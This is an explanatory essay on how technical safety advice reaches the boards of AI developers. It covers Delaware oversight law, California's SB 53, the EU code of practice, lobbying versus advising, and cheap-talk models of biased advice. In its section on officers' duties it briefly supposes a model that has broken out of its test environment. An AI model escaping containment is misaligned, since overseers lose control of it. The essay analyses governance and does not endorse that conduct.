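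| Reports from technical leaders | The heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft had never addressed the board | The chief aerospace safety officer reports to the full board at least twice a year | The settlement |
| Employees' concerns | Complaints stopped with managers | A new safety organisation can pass them to the directors, and the safety committee receives regular reports on them | The board, September 2019, and the settlement |
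| Directors' own expertise | The company had no required minimum | At least three directors must have a background in aviation, engineering or product safety | The settlement |

The settlement also created an ombudsperson with whom employees could raise concerns confidentially. But according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, so it would be awkward to get a concern about that officer to the directors.

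The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and neither the company nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, the Associated Press reported. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer put the directors' insurance cover at $550 million and the economic harm to Boeing at more than $20 billion. An objecting shareholder complained that no individual director had contributed anything. The settlement was therefore a weak financial deterrent, but it gave a named technical officer a regular hearing before the full board, which the general duty of oversight does not guarantee.

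In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders challenged Boeing's new arrangements in court, again accusing the directors of ignoring warnings. The court dismissed the case in August 2026 (Zurn, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

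By then the directors were hearing about safety at every board meeting, and their safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. They knew, for example, that employees were still certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and management had told them in 2023 that its efforts to fix this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn decided that this was not a "red flag", meaning a warning so clear that ignoring it would imply bad faith. Management was working on the problem, and its reports did not indicate that the board needed to act.

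If a report to the board describes a serious problem and management's plan for solving it, the directors may have no legal duty to do anything further. A technical adviser who thinks the plan is inadequate would need to get that judgement into the report, along with the decision the board should take, but may not have the chance if management writes the report.

The judgment also distinguishes legal risk from business risk, where directors have much more freedom. Many dangers from AI systems could count as business risks. Suppose evaluators find that a model can help unskilled attackers break into hospital networks. Releasing it might be reckless but legal, and a court could treat the release as a business decision that went wrong. Shareholders would reply that safety was central to the company, as it was at Blue Bell and Boeing, and that such a warning pointed to serious harm to the company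 itself. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

### What officers must pass on

A board cannot consider a warning that executives do not pass on. In January 2023, in a case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers, the senior executives who run a company, owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, alleging that he consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court allowed this claim to continue (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). It dismissed the claims against the directors in March (Goodwin, 2023).

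Under the ruling, officers must try to set up ways of gathering information within their own areas, and must deal with signs of serious trouble or report them upward. LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* notes that shareholders still have to show bad faith. A head of security at an AI company who counted as an officer, and who learned that a model had broken out of its test environment, would have to act, but could apparently satisfy the duty by fixing the problem without telling the directors. An ordinary evaluator or engineer is not an officer and has no such duty.

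### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to requiring directors to hear from technical staff. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. However, the act does not specify who must conduct the review or make the decision. A company could probably comply by publishing a process in which the chief executive consults nobody outside management.

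The act also requires the company to provide an anonymous internal channel for "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter", except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

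A safety researcher can therefore put a concern before the board without the chief executive's permission, but it may arrive too late to affect a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after designating it Critical. If an employee had reported a concern on the day of the designation, the directors might not have received it for almost three months, and the company would still have complied with SB 53. The quarterly rule also applies only to reports made through the channel. If a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group disagreed with a recommendation in an ordinary meeting, the act would not require anyone to tell the board.

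Covered employees are protected from retaliation if they report such dangers to a manager with authority over them, a colleague with power to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Other employees have protection when they report a violation of the law, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps:

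- **Who counts.** The definition of a covered employee could include most people who work on information security, or only a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection under the act, although developers often rely on them to test models.
- **Which dangers count.** The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of a few listed forms, which leave out a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out.
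- **How the channel works.** It has to be "reasonable", but the company's lawyers could run it, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee.
- **What standard applies.** An employee may use the channel in good faith but needs "reasonable cause" to have protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act.
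- **What retaliation costs.** The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation, which is trivial for a company of this size, although the employee can also sue.

The reasonable-cause standard may be the most important of these gaps for evaluators, because they often have to report that they cannot rule out a danger. OpenAI had this kind of evidence when it slowed Astra in August. An employee with a similar result would have to judge whether it amounted to a specific and substantial danger before knowing whether the law would protect them.

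SB 53 may also strengthen the Delaware duty. A large developer that does not follow its published framework violates California law, so the failure is a legal risk as well as a business one. Shareholders could then argue that a director who knew of the failure and ignored it acted in bad faith. This argument is speculative, and it would give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### The European code and New York's act

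The European Union's rules are more detailed about how a company should divide responsibility. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

Signatories must assign four tasks. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks. Executives who run activities such as research and product development must manage the risks that arise from them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development. Internal or external auditors give the overseeing body assurance that the system works. A company may divide the tasks differently if it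 can show that it has allocated them clearly.

The chapter also calls for the people who carry out these tasks to have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Staff who assess risks should have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to give an unbiased view, and should be able to challenge decisions. These provisions only partly solve the problem of advisers who answer to the person whose plans they review, since a chief risk officer may still depend on the chief executive for promotion. The company and the European regulators also have a lot of discretion in interpreting words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient".

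New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the act has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. Whistleblowers in New York already have broader protection in some respects. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's general law protects contractors as well as employees, and that it covers reports of dangers to the public even when no law has been broken. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

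### Influence, records and the fear of liability

None of these laws requires directors to follow technical advice. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general let a board committee halt a release, but they apply only to that company. Even so, a duty to listen can change behaviour. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the 2024 accident, and a factory inspection planned to include some of its members took place less than two weeks later. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court also noted that the board had agreed to slow production to improve quality and safety. The law was not the only reason for this response, because two fatal crashes had already given the directors ample reason to pay attention. The improved reporting also did not prevent the 2024 accident.

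A common objection is that liability makes people afraid to write things down. An engineer's email warning that a model could cause mass casualties may later appear in court, so a manager may suggest a phone call instead. Officers have an extra reason to avoid learning too much, since they now have a duty to act on what they know. Boeing's case offers some support for this concern, because Collins's sensible proposal for a meeting about quality became evidence that the directors had acted in bad faith. Legal privilege can also hide what lawyers told a company's leaders. The shareholders' counsel told the court that Boeing had blacked out, as privileged, much of what its lawyers advised the chief executive and board after the first crash.

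For directors, having no record of a safety discussion is usually more dangerous than having one. The shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents before suing Boeing's directors in 2019, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from those documents did not exist. A careful discussion of safety that nobody recorded would have been of little use to the directors at that stage. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm that advises companies, therefore told boards to document their oversight. The 2026 judgment strengthens the case for keeping records, because Zurn refused to treat extensive safety reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Delaware has also narrowed the records that shareholders can normally demand before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

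This answers the objection much better for directors than for the people below them. An engineer's email could still matter in a criminal case or a suit by injured customers, and shareholders are separately suing Boeing in federal court over what it told investors about safety. This probably leads to fuller board papers and more guarded emails, though lawsuits are poor evidence of that because they cannot show how many warnings people decided not to write. Fuller papers can also make advice easier to miss. In the suit over the 2024 accident, Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", which may well be true for a part-time director with several hundred pages to read before a meeting.

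## How does advising differ from lobbying?

Advising a board means informing its decision, while lobbying means pushing for a particular decision on behalf of an interest, usually without having been appointed to advise on it. Both can involve accurate data, and one engineer may do both in the same meeting. Most of what researchers and lawyers know about the difference comes from government, where lobbying is a paid profession and Congress has had to define it.

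### What American law counts as lobbying

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires people who do a good deal of lobbying to register and report regularly on their work. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, the Act's central term, "lobbying contact", means a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, regulation, government policy or a federal contract. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals. A person counts as a lobbyist if they are paid for the work, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying in any three-month period.

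Research counts toward that fifth of working time if the researcher intends, while doing it, for it to be used in a lobbying contact. An AI company's study of how its model handles cyberattacks could therefore count as lobbying if the company commissioned it for a meeting with a senator, but not if the company wanted it for its own engineers.

Federal lobbying disclosure rules leave out a lot of contact between technical staff and officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) exempts a company with its own lobbyists from registration if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm if it earns no more than $3,500 a quarter from the client. Most senior career civil servants are not covered officials. A chief scientist who spends a tenth of the year briefing federal officials need not register as a lobbyist, even if the briefings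 are persuasive.

Several of the act's exceptions cover what most people would call advice, including testimony to a congressional committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and participation in an official advisory committee. In an example from the House guidance, an agency pays a contractor for technical assistance. The contractor's technical discussions with officials are not lobbying contacts, because the contract requires them. The exception no longer applies if the contractor uses the same relationship to influence policy or win a new contract.

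Whether a contact counts as lobbying also depends on who makes it. In another of the guidance's examples, a lobbyist calls a member of Congress, whose chief of staff she used to be, to ask how a bill is progressing. The question would be routine from a stranger, but under the guidance, her call is presumed to be part of an effort to influence the member.

### What the law asks of official advisers

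A second law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers committees that the president or a federal agency uses to get advice from outside the government. There were 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

A committee cannot start work until someone files a charter that sets out its duties, expected costs and likely number of meetings. The committee normally expires after two years unless the government renews it. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), those who set up a committee should also ensure that its advice reflects its own independent judgement, not the wishes of a special interest or of the official who appointed it.

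Meetings are open to the public by default. Under the United States Code, the committee must keep detailed minutes and make its working papers available, and an agency that wants to close part of a meeting must give its reasons in writing. The agency still has considerable control, because its head usually chooses the members and a federal official approves the agenda and can end a meeting.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes the committees it covers advisory only, but when a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the president has a year to tell Congress either what the government proposes to do about them or why it will do nothing. A company could easily adopt a similar rule for its safety committee.

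The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, explains in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the act contains no rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules come from the general law on federal employees, and whether they apply depends on how a committee member joined. A special government employee, who may serve for up to 130 days a year with or without pay, must give their own best judgement and disclose their finances. The official who appointed them can waive a conflict if the government's need for their service outweighs it. A representative member speaks for a group such as an industry or a trade union. Agencies expect representatives to be biased, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that agencies do not check them for conflicts.

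The most openly interested members therefore face the fewest checks. This makes sense if everyone at the table knows in what capacity each member is speaking, but is dangerous otherwise. In 2010 President Barack Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees because their position gave special interests access that other citizens lacked. The government later let lobbyists serve again as representatives.

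Neither law governs advice inside a company. OpenAI's directors are not covered officials, and its Safety Advisory Group does not advise the government. A product manager can press the board every week to approve a launch without registering anywhere. A board can fill its technical panel with people who all agree, and the panel can meet in private and keep no minutes, though Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a reason to keep some. Companies can still borrow the distinctions in these laws, which Congress and the agencies have had decades to work out.

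### How lobbyists use information

Political scientists have found it surprisingly hard to show that lobbyists buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) discusses a careful study which estimated that American farm groups had bought votes on a major 1985 bill by adding only $180 to their contributions. The paper suggests that this price is implausibly low, since even a poor academic could occasionally afford it.

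In *Campaign Contributions and Access* (1995), the economist David Austen-Smith starts from the common idea that donors pay for a hearing so that they can give a legislator information that bears on a decision. If legislators knew exactly what every donor wanted, this theory would imply that groups give most to the legislators who agree with them least, but studies keep finding the opposite. Austen-Smith therefore models the contribution as a signal of what the donor wants, which affects how much a legislator expects to learn from a meeting.

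In Austen-Smith's later models, money can buy a lobbyist access to legislators, but only information can change their decisions. In *Allocating Access for Information and Contributions* (1998), legislators in effect set a price for access and have to choose between meetings that would inform them and meetings that would bring in funds. Lobbyists in this model can choose where to get their information, but they cannot misrepresent it when they argue for a policy. In *Endogenous Informational Lobbying* (1997), bias can still enter because some people are willing to pay more than others to be heard, and because those who get a hearing choose which argument to make.

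A decision-maker can get a distorted picture without hearing anything false if something other than the quality of the evidence determines who speaks to them. Directors don't sell places on their agenda, but they would have the same problem if, for example, the revenue at stake or a friendship with the chief executive determined who spoke to them.

Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying is meant to help legislators pursue aims they already share with the lobbyist, not to change their minds. Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their aim were persuasion. A legislator has too few staff and too little time to work on everything she cares about. If a lobbyist who shares her aim gives her research, political intelligence and draft text, she will do more on that issue than on others, though her opinion hasn't changed.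 The theory also explains why legislators readily meet with think tanks that have no money to give. Hall and Deardorff present it as an addition to the older theories, since lobbyists do sometimes try to persuade, but they argue that the conditions for this are fairly uncommon.

This kind of help may matter a great deal on a board. OpenAI's nonprofit directors, for example, may have no full-time staff. If so, whoever writes their briefing papers or suggests questions for management could have a large effect without persuading them of anything. A product team gives similar help to a chief executive who already wants to launch when it prepares the slides and drafts replies to likely safety objections.

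### Who gets a meeting

The effect of money on political access is hard to measure because donors mostly support politicians who would have been glad to meet them anyway. Kalla and Broockman addressed this problem with a randomised experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party and had not yet sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen local members of the group, all of them political donors, were ready to attend.

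The group sent every office almost the same email. In about a third of the emails, chosen at random, the group described the visitors as "local campaign donors", and in the rest as "local constituents". No email claimed that the visitors had donated to the representative who received it.

| Who the office made available | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
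| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Groups labeled as donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met with someone more senior. This distinction is useful for technical advisers too, since a company can truthfully report that it consulted its safety team when the team met only with a junior manager.

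The top row is based on only about eight offices in one group and three in the other. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that an office might have taken the word "donors" to mean that the advocacy group cared more about the bill. The experiment measured access rather than influence. Only nine representatives went on to sponsor the bill during the study, too few to show whether the better meetings achieved anything, and the proportions were equal in the two groups.

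Personal connections are also worth money. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, their revenue fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior. The lobbyists still had their knowledge of subjects such as tax law, so the lost revenue is a reasonable estimate of what clients had been paying for the connection. It may include payment for some expertise, however, because knowing how a particular senator thinks also becomes useless when that senator leaves.

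In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi used American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 to compare the roles of connections and expertise. When a politician moved to a committee dealing with different issues, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up those issues, which suggests that they weren't mainly selling expertise in a subject. Experts earned more than other lobbyists, but well-connected lobbyists earned a considerably larger premium.

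All of this evidence comes from Congress, and nobody has published a comparable experiment inside an AI company. The effect of donations may not carry over at all, because directors don't need campaign funds, but the findings on connections seem more likely to apply. A researcher who gets a hearing because one director trusts them could lose that access when the director leaves. A standing right to brief a committee would protect against this.

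### What scientists do when they advise

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy, describes several roles that an expert can take. A pure scientist does research and stays out of decisions, though Pielke doubts that such people exist. A science arbiter answers questions that scientific methods can settle. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker sets out the available options and may add new ones. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without telling them which to choose.

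Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An arbiter would report how often the model broke into a test network. An advocate would call for a three-month delay. A broker might explain what would probably happen if the company released the model to everyone, limited it to vetted security firms, switched off some functions or waited.

Pielke has no objection to advocacy, which he considers fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a preference as though it were a scientific finding. An evaluator who wanted a delay could do this by describing a fairly clear result as inconclusive. So could one who wanted a launch, by choosing an easy test. Pielke recommends committees for arbitration and brokering because individuals have blind spots and seldom know everything relevant. Committees are not immune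 either. He has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, of stealth advocacy, as a review recounts in Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

His roles do not quite separate advising from lobbying. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to recommend whether to deploy a model, which narrows the choice as an advocate would. But the company set up the group to make those recommendations, so it would be odd to call it a lobby.

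Supplying information does not distinguish lobbying from advising either. Austen-Smith's lobbyists, once they have access, only supply information, and they do so honestly. The contractor in the House guidance could give the same official the same facts one day as technical assistance and the next as part of a bid for new work. A director therefore cannot tell advice from lobbying just by asking whether a presentation is accurate.

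### Five questions to ask about an adviser

The difference lies in the terms on which a person speaks, and five questions bring most of it out.

One way to tell advising from lobbying is to check who asked for the advice. Many exceptions in American lobbying law cover people answering an official's request, while a lobbyist usually has to seek a hearing. An invitation is fairly weak evidence, though, because friends can arrange one, and some of the most important warnings are unsolicited. For example, the Boeing manager who wrote about his "internal warning bells" in 2018 was not answering a question from the board.

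One difference between advising and lobbying is whom the person serves. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist acts for a client. On an advisory committee, a special government employee owes the government their own judgement, while a representative speaks for a group. Inside a company, everybody nominally serves the same employer, so it is more useful to ask which outcome the adviser would count as a success. For a sales director whose targets assume an October launch, that outcome is approval to launch, even before any test results are in.

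Lobbying law relies heavily on who pays whom, presumably because payment is often the easiest fact to check. Registered lobbyists must name affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 towards the work in a quarter, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. But a salary is a poor guide to loyalty in an AI company, because the evaluator and the sales director are both on the payroll. Bonuses, shares and the power to promote people are better guides.

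The duty to report unwelcome findings is probably the most important difference between advising and lobbying, because leaving out findings can bias a report even when everything in it is true. A lobbyist may choose the best argument and omit the rest, while an adviser in the full sense must include tests with unfavorable results. This duty is only useful if somebody can check that the adviser has met it, for example by comparing the report with a list of tests that the team drew up beforehand.

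An honest report does not become lobbying because the adviser later campaigns for a cause. However, advisers who plan to campaign publicly have a reason to shape their private advice to suit the campaign, and decision-makers may stop confiding in them. Yet a strict ban on campaigning would silence even advisers who discover that a company is ignoring a serious danger. A reasonable compromise is to let advisers campaign openly once they have given their full findings, provided they make clear that they no longer speak as the company's adviser.

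No answer settles the matter alone, and few people will be advisers on all five counts.

### Four cases

| | Safety researcher briefing a board | Product team arguing for launch | Employees petitioning a government | Technology executives on the Defense Innovation Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked?** | The board or its committee | Often nobody, though management may welcome it | Nobody | The US Department of Defense |
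| **Whom do they serve?** | The company, through its directors | The company, with a stake in the product | Themselves and a cause | The government officially, and an employer or investors as well |
| **Who pays?** | The company | The company | Usually nobody, for the petition itself | Mainly their own companies |
| **Must they report unwelcome findings?** | Yes, if company rules require it | Not usually | No | The law requires independent judgement and open records |
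| **May they campaign afterwards?** | Within limits set by confidentiality | Yes, inside the company | Yes, the petition is a campaign | Yes, subject to conflict rules |

A researcher who briefs a board on whether to release an AI system is mainly an adviser, but this depends on the terms of the briefing. If the directors asked for all the test results, the researcher has to show them the reassuring ones too. Asking a sympathetic director for a private word before the vote, in order to stop the release, is closer to lobbying, even if the researcher is right about the danger.

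The product team is lobbying in the ordinary sense, which is not improper. Directors need to know what a delay would cost, and the people who built the product are often the best at explaining it. But if the same team also writes the safety assessment, its advocacy reaches the board as a technical finding. The European code tries to prevent this by requiring that the executive who monitors risk not also run product development.

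Employees who petition a government are advocates by almost every criterion. But American law would often not treat them as lobbyists, because they have no paying client and because the law exempts material distributed to the public.

The Defense Innovation Board is harder to classify. The Pentagon set it up in 2016 to advise the secretary of defense on new technology, and filled it with people from companies, universities and research institutes. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its first chairman and served until 2020. When he took the post, he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The board came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and its meetings were usually open to the public. Its members were advisers if judged by who asked for the advice and how openly the board gave it.

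Yet the board existed partly to bring Silicon Valley's methods and technology into the military, and some of its members came from companies that stood to gain if the military bought more of that technology. An executive could sincerely and correctly believe that the Pentagon needed better commercial software, and still help their own industry by saying so. Conflict-of-interest rules are better at catching a member who recommends a contract with their employer than one whose general advice would enrich the whole industry.

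The Pentagon could hardly have avoided conflicts of interest entirely, because it wanted people who knew how modern software companies work, and most of them worked for one or had shares in one. In 2026 it merged the board with its older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, but the merger does not remove the problem, because the people with the expertise still tend to have ties to the industry. AI developers have the same difficulty when they look for outside experts on frontier models, since many of the best qualified have worked for a developer or hope to.

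### Do safety staff lobby too?

Safety staff have interests too. A safety team's budget and standing tend to grow when its managers are worried, and a researcher who has spent years warning about a danger would find it awkward to report that it had not appeared. Many joined because they believe in a cause. A director as worried about losing control of AI as Paul Christiano would almost certainly care about the result of a test. Other interests favour deployment. Employees who own shares in the company lose money if a delay hurts its value, and safety staff may want to stay on good terms with colleagues who have spent months working towards a launch.

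The objection is correct about motives, but the five questions are mostly about obligations. An evaluator with strong opinions can still have a duty to report a result that contradicts them. OpenAI, for example, sets the scores that count as dangerous before testing, leaving less room to decide afterwards what a disappointing result means. The product team has no similar obligation and can leave a bad customer survey out of its slides without breaking a rule. Directors are therefore justified in treating the evaluator's report differently, even if they suspect that both sides care equally about the outcome.

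The reply is weaker where the rules leave more to judgement, as in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In such a case, an evaluator's convictions or a manager's hopes can affect the conclusion without anyone breaching a duty. A company can limit the effect by having a second team with different views examine the same evidence, or by asking evaluators to put their results and their recommendation in separate documents. Neither step makes the evaluators neutral, and directors who know that a report's author wants a delay may still discount the report, including the parts that are true.

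## Why is technical advice filtered or discounted on its way up?

Directors may be acting sensibly when they discount a report because its author wants a delay. An adviser with a stake in a decision has a motive to slant the evidence, and a board that ignored this would be easy to mislead. But when a board discounts advice, it also loses true information and gives advisers a reason to exaggerate or keep quiet. Economists have worked out how much information gets through when both sides are perfectly rational. Psychologists have found that people also discount advisers who have nothing to gain by misleading them.

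### Advice from an interested party

Much of the economic theory starts from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its model, one person knows something and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for any message, and the listener cannot check it.

Suppose the safety of an AI system, *s*, is a number from 0 to 1, and the board at first considers every value equally likely. The chief executive knows *s* exactly. The board chooses how permissive to be, *a*, on the same scale, where a low value keeps the system inside the company and a high value releases it to everyone with few restrictions. The board wants permissiveness to match safety, and its loss is (*a* − *s*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The chief executive wants permissiveness to exceed safety by an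 amount *b*, and has a loss of (*a* − *s* − *b*)².

Suppose the disagreement, *b*, is only 0.05. If the system's safety is 0.50, the chief executive would like the board to choose 0.55, and would report 0.55 if the board believed exact figures. Once the board learned to subtract 0.05, the chief executive would report 0.60, and the board would have to subtract more. The board therefore cannot trust any exact figure, even though the two sides nearly agree.

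The chief executive can still send the board a vaguer message, naming only which of a few ranges the system falls into, such as "dangerous", "doubtful" or "safe". This message is credible if the chief executive would never gain by naming the wrong range. The board then acts as if the system were in the middle of the named range, which is its best guess.

To find the cut-offs, take one range that runs from *x* to *y* and the next one up, from *y* to *z*. The board responds to the lower message with (*x* + *y*)/2 and to the higher one with (*y* + *z*)/2. If the system's safety is exactly *y*, the chief executive must be indifferent between the two messages, so the chief executive's ideal choice, *y* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two responses:

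*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4, and therefore *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 in this example. If the lowest of three ranges has length *L*, the others have lengths *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *L* is about 0.133 and the cut-offs are at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would need a total length of 4*L* + 1.2, which is more than 1, so the board can distinguish at most three messages. Two ranges are possible only if 4*b* is less than 1, so the board learns nothing when *b* is 0.25 or more.

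The highest range is also the widest. A board that hears "safe" knows only that the system's safety is between 0.467 and 1, so it responds with the midpoint, 0.733. For a system at 0.50, that response is far more permissive than even the chief executive wanted. "Dangerous" is much more precise, because it covers only the bottom 13% of the scale. The board therefore learns more from bad news than from good news when the person reporting wants to launch.

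The table gives the board's average loss as a share of what it would lose if it knew nothing about the system. The final column shows the loss if the board let the chief executive decide.

| Chief executive's bias, *b* | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Loss if the board decides after hearing advice | Loss if the chief executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 19% | 3% |
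| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 37% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 73% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 100% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, the board does better to leave the decision to the chief executive unless *b* is above about 0.29, because a slightly biased decision that uses all the information is better than an unbiased one that uses little of it. This is a respectable argument for the delegation that AI developers practise, but it relies on a loss function that treats too much caution and too much permissiveness as equally bad. If releasing a dangerous system could kill thousands of people, a board should worry much more about being too permissive. A chief executive mainly concerned with an October launch would then be further from the board's view than a *b* of 0.05 suggests.

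The chief executive also loses from being disbelieved. On average, the chief executive's loss is the board's loss plus *b*², so both would gain if the chief executive could commit in advance to being honest. This gives a company's leaders a selfish reason to accept independent testing. Distrust can also sustain itself. If the board ignores everything it hears, the chief executive has no reason to say anything informative, and the board is then right to ignore it.

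### When a second adviser helps

A board can try to get around the problem by asking someone else. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction.

If the chief executive calls a doubtful system safe and the board turns to a head of product who also wants to launch, the head of product has no reason to correct an exaggeration that helps them both. A head of safety who would rather wait does have a reason to correct it, but may exaggerate the danger. The board learns most when the head of safety agrees with the chief executive, because it can give a lot of weight to someone who wants a delay but still accepts that the system is safe enough.

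Two opposed experts who each speak once still do not reveal everything. Krishna and Morgan show that they may do so if they can rebut each other in a longer debate. A board might therefore learn more from a meeting where the heads of product and safety answer each other's points than from separate memos.

The experts' biases must actually be opposed, and job titles don't guarantee that. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may believe in caution but also lean towards launch because they hope the chief executive will reappoint them. The theory also assumes that the second expert knows as much as the first. A director's friend from a university might have the opposite bias to management but little information to contradict it with.

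### What the theory leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, advisers can say anything, but much technical advice comes with evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with theories in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In that case, a board may be able to learn everything its advisers know by treating silence as a bad sign. An executive whose system got an excellent score will show it. The board will infer that an executive who shows nothing has a worse score, so an executive with a good score will want to show it too. The argument continues down the scale until only an executive with the worst score has no reason to show it, and the board can infer that score from the silence.

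This works only if the board knows that a result exists. If the board doesn't know whether a test was run, an executive can hide a bad result by claiming that it wasn't. Giving the board a list of planned tests before testing starts removes this excuse. Directors can also check some claims about procedure. For example, they can ask the company's lawyers whether a system needs a safety review, which was the question in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Judgements are harder to verify. A director can confirm that a system broke into eight of ten test networks, but not that the evaluators were right to consider the tests inconclusive.

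The theory also leaves out reputation, because its adviser speaks only once. Real advisers advise the same board repeatedly, and a chief executive who called a bad system safe will have trouble persuading the directors next time. This should make advisers more honest, but it could also make them timid, since an evaluator who raises a false alarm may lose credibility too. Warning of a severe but unlikely danger is especially risky for an adviser, because someone who correctly warns of a 5% chance of disaster will appear to have been wrong 19 times out of 20.

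Finally, in the theory, the board knows exactly how biased its adviser is, but real directors rarely do. They may mistake a neutral evaluator for a campaigner, or trust a chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Stricter oversight can leave a board less informed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers directors who both advise the chief executive and monitor them. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice, but also gives the directors more to object to. Because independent directors are tougher monitors, the chief executive may prefer to tell them less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management, because the chief executive will share more with it.

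The argument applies rather well to safety committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is independent and can halt a release, which makes it more willing and able to act on bad news but also gives management more reason to keep early doubts to itself. A chief executive might informally mention an odd test result to a sympathetic director, but wait for a second round of tests before telling someone who could stop the launch.

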